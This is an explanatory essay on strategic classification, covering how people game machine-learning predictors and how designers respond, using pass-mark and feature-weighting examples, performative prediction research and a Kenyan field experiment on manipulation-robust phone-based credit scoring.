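*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office might want to count the books. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy many and leave them unread in an attic.

The model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant:

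1. Jury publishes a rule, f, which says which features it will accept.
2. Contestant, whose features are x, sees the rule and may change them to y at a cost of c(x, y).
3. Jury applies the rule to the features that Contestant now displays.

Contestant wants Jury to accept her, but won't spend more than acceptance is worth. Jury wants its decision to fit her *original* features. Its payoff is the probability of getting a person right,

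P(h(x) = f(Δ(x)))

where h(x) is the correct decision about someone who started with features x, and Δ(x) stands for the features she ends up with. Jury knows the costs and moves first, so it can work out how people would respond to each rule before it commits itself to one. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

### Moving the pass mark

In a hypothetical example, a predictor scores the voices of 1,000 people from 1 to 10 by how Scottish they sound. There are 100 people at each natural score, and the genuine Scots are those who naturally score 6 or more. Passing brings a prize worth 1, and each extra point takes 0.5 in coaching and effort.

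If the pass mark is 6, anyone who starts at 4 or above can reach it without spending more than the prize is worth. (Someone at 4 only breaks even, but we assume she goes ahead.) The predictor therefore gives the prize to 200 English people. If it moves the mark to 8, people at 4 and 5 would have to spend 2 and 1.5 to win a prize worth 1, so they don't try. Everyone who starts at 6 or above can still pass, and the predictor is right about all 1,000 people.

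The new mark is the old one plus the number of points people are willing to climb, which is the prize divided by the cost of a point: 6 + 1/0.5 = 8. This only works if the scale is long enough. With a prize worth 3, people would climb six points, so the mark would have to be 12. The scale stops at 10, and even with the mark set there, everyone from 4 upwards would pass. The predictor has the same problem when the prize is a million dollars and a voice coach costs $1,000, because imitation again costs less than it gains, contrary to Spence's condition.

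It also matters that gaining a point takes everyone the same effort. If half the people at each score are good mimics who need only 0.25 units of effort per point, they can raise their scores by four points while the rest raise theirs by two. No pass mark then classifies more than 90% of people correctly. A mark of 8 lets in 100 English mimics, and a mark of 10 keeps out 100 Scots who are bad at exaggerating their own accent.

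A higher mark also doesn't help against Scots who decide to take both boxes. Hardt and colleagues assume that each person's original features determine the correct decision about her. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has to predict a choice that people haven't made yet, and learning the predictor's rule can change that choice.

For costs like these, Hardt and colleagues prove that a pass mark is the best kind of rule. They call a cost function *separable* if it has the form

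c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

so that the cost of moving is the price of the features you want less the value of those you have, and moving down is free. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. If Jury accepts several combinations of features, people who need to change will choose the cheapest, so only the price of that one affects who gets in. Jury can therefore rank all combinations by price and look for the best cutoff. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that does this from a sample of people whose correct classification Jury knows.

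Hardt and colleagues prove that without such a cost structure, getting very close to the best possible rule can be NP-hard, even if Jury already knows the correct decision about everyone. No known algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

The researchers tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They defined the cost of changing a feature as the revenue a spammer would lose. Removing a link to malware is expensive because the link is the point of the message, while adding words costs almost nothing. Although the researchers deliberately gave the algorithm a somewhat inaccurate cost function, it did better than a standard classifier with even a little gaming. But they calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing real ones, so the test doesn't show whether people behave as the model assumes.

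### What a higher mark costs genuine Scots

At a mark of 6, no Scot has to do anything to pass. At 8, a Scot with a natural score of 6 must spend the full value of the prize to thicken her accent, and one with a score of 7 must spend half of it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost that deserving people would have to pay for acceptance the *social burden*. With everyone again paying 0.5 a point, the marks compare as follows:

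| Pass mark | Who passes, by natural score | Right decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 and above | 80% | 0 |
| 7 | 5 and above | 90% | 0.10 |
| 8 | 6 and above | 100% | 0.30 |
| 9 | 7 and above | 90% | 0.60 |

People spend a total of 150 on their accents at every one of these marks. English imitators pay all of it when the mark is 6, and Scots pay all of it when the mark is 8. Raising the mark from 6 to 8 therefore stops the English from wasting money on coaching but makes Scots waste the same amount.

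Milli and colleagues show that this pattern holds generally if looking more deserving always takes more effort and looking less deserving takes none. As the mark rises, accuracy increases to a single peak and then falls, while the burden on genuine applicants never decreases. Any mark that is more accurate than the one the predictor would use if nobody responded also imposes a greater burden. A mark of 9 is a mistake on both counts, but between 6 and 8 the predictor has to trade accuracy against the burden on genuine applicants.

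The burden can also fall unequally. For good mimics, each point gained adds 0.25 to the burden, and their average burden at a mark of 8 is 0.15, half that of other Scots. The gap between the two groups grows from 0.05 at a mark of 7 to 0.15 at a mark of 8. Milli and colleagues find that, in general, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as an institution becomes more accurate, and they illustrate this with data on US credit scores. They argue that in many cases the mark should lie between the two extremes. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a training method that lets the institution adjust this balance directly.

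### Giving the feature less weight

A predictor that gives graded rewards can also make a feature less worth faking. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study a designer who faces a trade-off. If the reward depends more strongly on the data, people manipulate the data more, which makes the data less informative.

A small example shows how this works. Let the target be a number y, and let a person's natural score be exactly y. The predictor's forecast is b times the score she displays, plus a constant, and she receives a reward equal to the forecast. She raises her score by g × b, where g is her skill at faking, so people fake more when the weight b is larger. The predictor can use the constant to correct for average faking, but it can't see who is good at it. Its remaining error is (1 − b)y − b²g, measured from the average. If y and g are unrelated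 and each has a variance of 1, the mean squared error is

(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the price of ignoring some of what the score reveals, and the second is the noise that faking adds.

| Weight on the score (b) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The best weight here is 0.59. A weight of 1, which would be perfect if nobody faked, is no better here than ignoring the score. If everyone were equally good at faking, the second term would vanish and a weight of 1 would be perfect again, because the predictor could subtract the same amount from every score. Underweighting the score therefore helps only when people differ in their skill at faking in ways the predictor can't observe.

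The predictor also has to stick to its chosen weight. At a weight of 0.59, people fake relatively little, and a statistician looking at the resulting scores would recommend a weight of 0.74. If people expect the predictor to switch to 0.74, they will fake more from the start. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the predictor therefore does better by committing in advance to a lower weight than the data seem to justify.

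### Retraining the rule

A predictor that doesn't know how hard a feature is to imitate could update its rule after seeing what people choose, but this can go badly in the accent case. Suppose all 900 English two-boxers have learned the accent, so that sounding Scottish is now a sign of two-boxing. The predictor starts filling boxes for people who sound English instead. The 900 imitators then return to their own voices, a Scottish accent becomes a sign of one-boxing again, and the predictor switches back. If the Scots never change their accents or choices, its forecasts are right 45% of the time in one round and 10% in the next.

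*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies retraining in general. It calls a rule *performatively stable* if it is the best rule for the data that people produce in response to it, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. The framework covers imitation, but it also covers cases where a rule changes the outcome it predicts. For example, if all 2,000 people understand that a predictor reads only accents, they will all take both boxes. A predictor that then leaves every box empty is always right, so its rule is stable even though nobody gets the million.

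A stable rule is not necessarily the best one available. In the weighting example, a predictor that starts with a weight of 1 and retrains moves to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and eventually settles at 0.68. Its error there is 0.32, slightly worse than the 0.29 it could have had by committing to 0.59. Each time it retrains, it finds the best weight for the faking that has just occurred, without allowing for how the new weight will change the faking.

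Retraining may also never settle. The early results on performative prediction show that it settles if the rule only slightly influences the data. But if skill at faking has a variance of 10 instead of 1, the weight on the score ends up alternating between about 0.89 and 0.11. In the rounds with the higher weight, the predictor's error is six times what it would be without the score.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, found the same behaviour in a simulation with three features, where the most informative feature was also the easiest to manipulate. A standard regression gave that feature a weight of 3.01. After people responded, retraining cut the weight to −0.02, then restored it to 3.01, and the weights were still swinging after 1,000 rounds. Each rule fitted the previous round's data well but predicted badly once people responded to it, with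 squared errors of about 4,200 and 1,490 in the first two rounds. A rule that allowed for manipulation from the start had a squared error of about 7. If nobody had manipulated anything, its error would still have been about 7, compared with 0.25 for the regression.

Later work has widened the conditions under which retraining settles. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes extensions to several predictors retraining at once and to generative models trained on their own output. These extensions still need some restriction on how the data shift. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, removes the requirement that the rule's influence be small. If part of the target doesn't depend on the rule, such as a product's intrinsic quality, suitably regularised retraining converges to the direction of that stable part.

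Regularising often means penalising large weights. In the example with a variance of 10, adding the squared weight to the error that the predictor minimises is enough to stop the swings. The weight settles at 0.33, very close to the best value of 0.32, though a different penalty might have left it further away. Hardt's theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, which used no penalty, but it does weaken the case for thinking that retraining normally leads to endless swings. Even a predictor that eventually settles may make many expensive mistakes first, and its later accuracy does little for people whose loan applications it has already wrongly rejected.

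### Using features that cause the behaviour

Reading books might help a child at school, unlike buying them for the attic. If an admissions office could reward reading, parents who responded to the rule would make their children better students, and the forecast would remain true. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes such *improvement*, which changes both the feature and the target, from *gaming*, which changes only the feature.

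A fake Scottish accent is gaming, since it has no effect on which boxes the speaker takes. A predictor might instead fill the box for anyone who has taken a course in decision theory that turns half of all two-boxers into one-boxers. If all 2,000 people enrol, the 1,000 who were already one-boxers are joined by 500 converts, and the forecast is right 75% of the time. The certificate can no longer separate one-boxers from two-boxers, because everyone has it. The forecasts are fairly accurate only because the rule has changed what people do. This might please a school that wants better students, but it is much less useful for a predictor meant only to tell people apart.

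The predictor must also find out which features cause the behavior it predicts. Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. Records showing that people who took the course usually one-box aren't enough, since one-boxers may simply be more likely to enjoy decision theory and take the course. The predictor could offer the course to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare the boxes they choose. This experiment measures the effect on the choice itself, whereas the earlier one, which coached a random half in a Scottish accent, measured the effect on the *forecast*.

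The features a predictor reads are often a mix of causes of the outcome and mere correlates. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) allows for both, dropping the usual assumption that changing a person's features does not affect the true outcome. Its learning method has to anticipate that people will change their features in response to the rule and that some of those changes will alter the outcome.

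People can fool a predictor even when it relies on a genuine cause. For example, it sees a certificate rather than what a student has learned, and people can forge certificates or sleep through lectures. Björkegren and colleagues object more generally to sorting features into safe and unsafe ones, because this treats the safe features as impossible to manipulate and the rest as effortless to manipulate, when people can change most behaviour with some effort or expense.

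### Keeping the rule secret

Secrecy seems the easiest defence, since an English person who doesn't know that the predictor listens for accents has no reason to fake one. Companies that score borrowers use it, but Hardt and colleagues argue that it isn't robust, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out how a digital lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

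Secrecy can also make the predictor less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the increase in the predictor's error when people have to guess the rule. In the pass-mark example, error increases when the true mark is 8 but people believe it is 7. A Scot with a natural score of 7 thinks she has already passed and does nothing. One who starts at 6 raises her score only to 7. The predictor rejects both, along with the English people who climbed from 5 to 7, and classifies 80% of people correctly instead of 100%.

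If people guess that the cutoff is 9 instead, Scots at 6 give up, because the prize isn't worth adding three points. Those at 7 add two points when one would have been enough. The predictor classifies 90% of people correctly.

For rules with a single cutoff, Ghalme and colleagues give a condition under which secrecy does harm. Under some further assumptions about the population and how well people guess, the price of opacity is positive exactly when the share of people whose result changes because they guessed wrongly is more than twice the published rule's error rate. In the example, the published mark of 8 makes no errors, so secrecy does harm if a wrong guess changes anyone's result.

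This compares a secret rule with a public one when the predictor has already allowed for people's responses. A secret mark of 6 would do even better if nobody tried to change their accent, because the predictor would be right about everyone and no Scot would have to spend anything. How much secrecy helps depends on whether people who don't know the rule do nothing or act on a bad guess.

### A field experiment in Kenya

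Björkegren and colleagues tested these ideas on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. In Kenya, where 27% of adults had a digital loan at the time, lenders commonly use an app to track how applicants use their phones and score their credit from the data. The researchers built a similar app, which recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they paid people according to forecasts of other traits, including income and intelligence.

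The researchers first recorded how people used their phones without incentives. Then, each week, they randomly assigned participants to payments for changing a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call. From the responses, they estimated a cost parameter for each behaviour, which measures how hard it is to manipulate. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, this parameter was about 14 times as high for making calls as for sending texts, and more than twice as high for receiving calls as for making them. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), also reports large differences between people, of the kind that make underweighting worthwhile. Those at the 90th percentile of skill found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

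The researchers then compared two ways of making forecasts. The standard method chose a few features and weights that best fitted people's ordinary behaviour. The robust method used estimates of how hard each behaviour was to change to choose weights that would still work after people changed their behaviour in response. In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for example, that they had a high income. Some knew only which trait the app was predicting. Others saw the full formula in plain language, with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts. Nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later faced a hidden formula for that trait.

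Revealing the formula made the standard rules perform 23% worse, but the robust rules only 9.3% worse (about 8% in the 2020 version). The robust method therefore removed 59% of the loss in performance. The standard error on that figure is 18.7 percentage points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the loss. The robust rules were also more accurate on average. This is much better evidence than a simulation, because people were trying to earn real money by fooling the predictor.

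Phone use predicted income poorly even before the rule was revealed, though. In the 2020 version, it explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so the typical error was only about 1% smaller than from guessing the average for everyone. By the appendix's estimates, revealing the standard income rule would raise its typical error about 9%, from $3.57 to $3.88. Paying everyone the same would then be more accurate. The robust rule's error would rise only from $3.58 to $3.59, so it would keep most of its small advantage over paying everyone the same.

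The researchers had to run weeks of experiments to learn the costs, which few predictors could do. They also tried asking people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. By the model's estimate, an income rule based on those answers would have an error of $3.64 after disclosure, so the survey would provide about four-fifths of the improvement. The researchers didn't test this rule on participants, so the estimate relies on the model's account of how people respond.

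The stakes were also low. Average weekly payments were similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya, about $4.80. To allow for tricks that people might discover over time, the researchers held focus groups on the best ways to manipulate each behaviour and discussed these methods with participants when they joined. But hardly anyone will spend months practising for five dollars. For a prize of a million, some people would hire an expert, such as the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards, and the researchers would have to estimate again how hard each behaviour is to manipulate.
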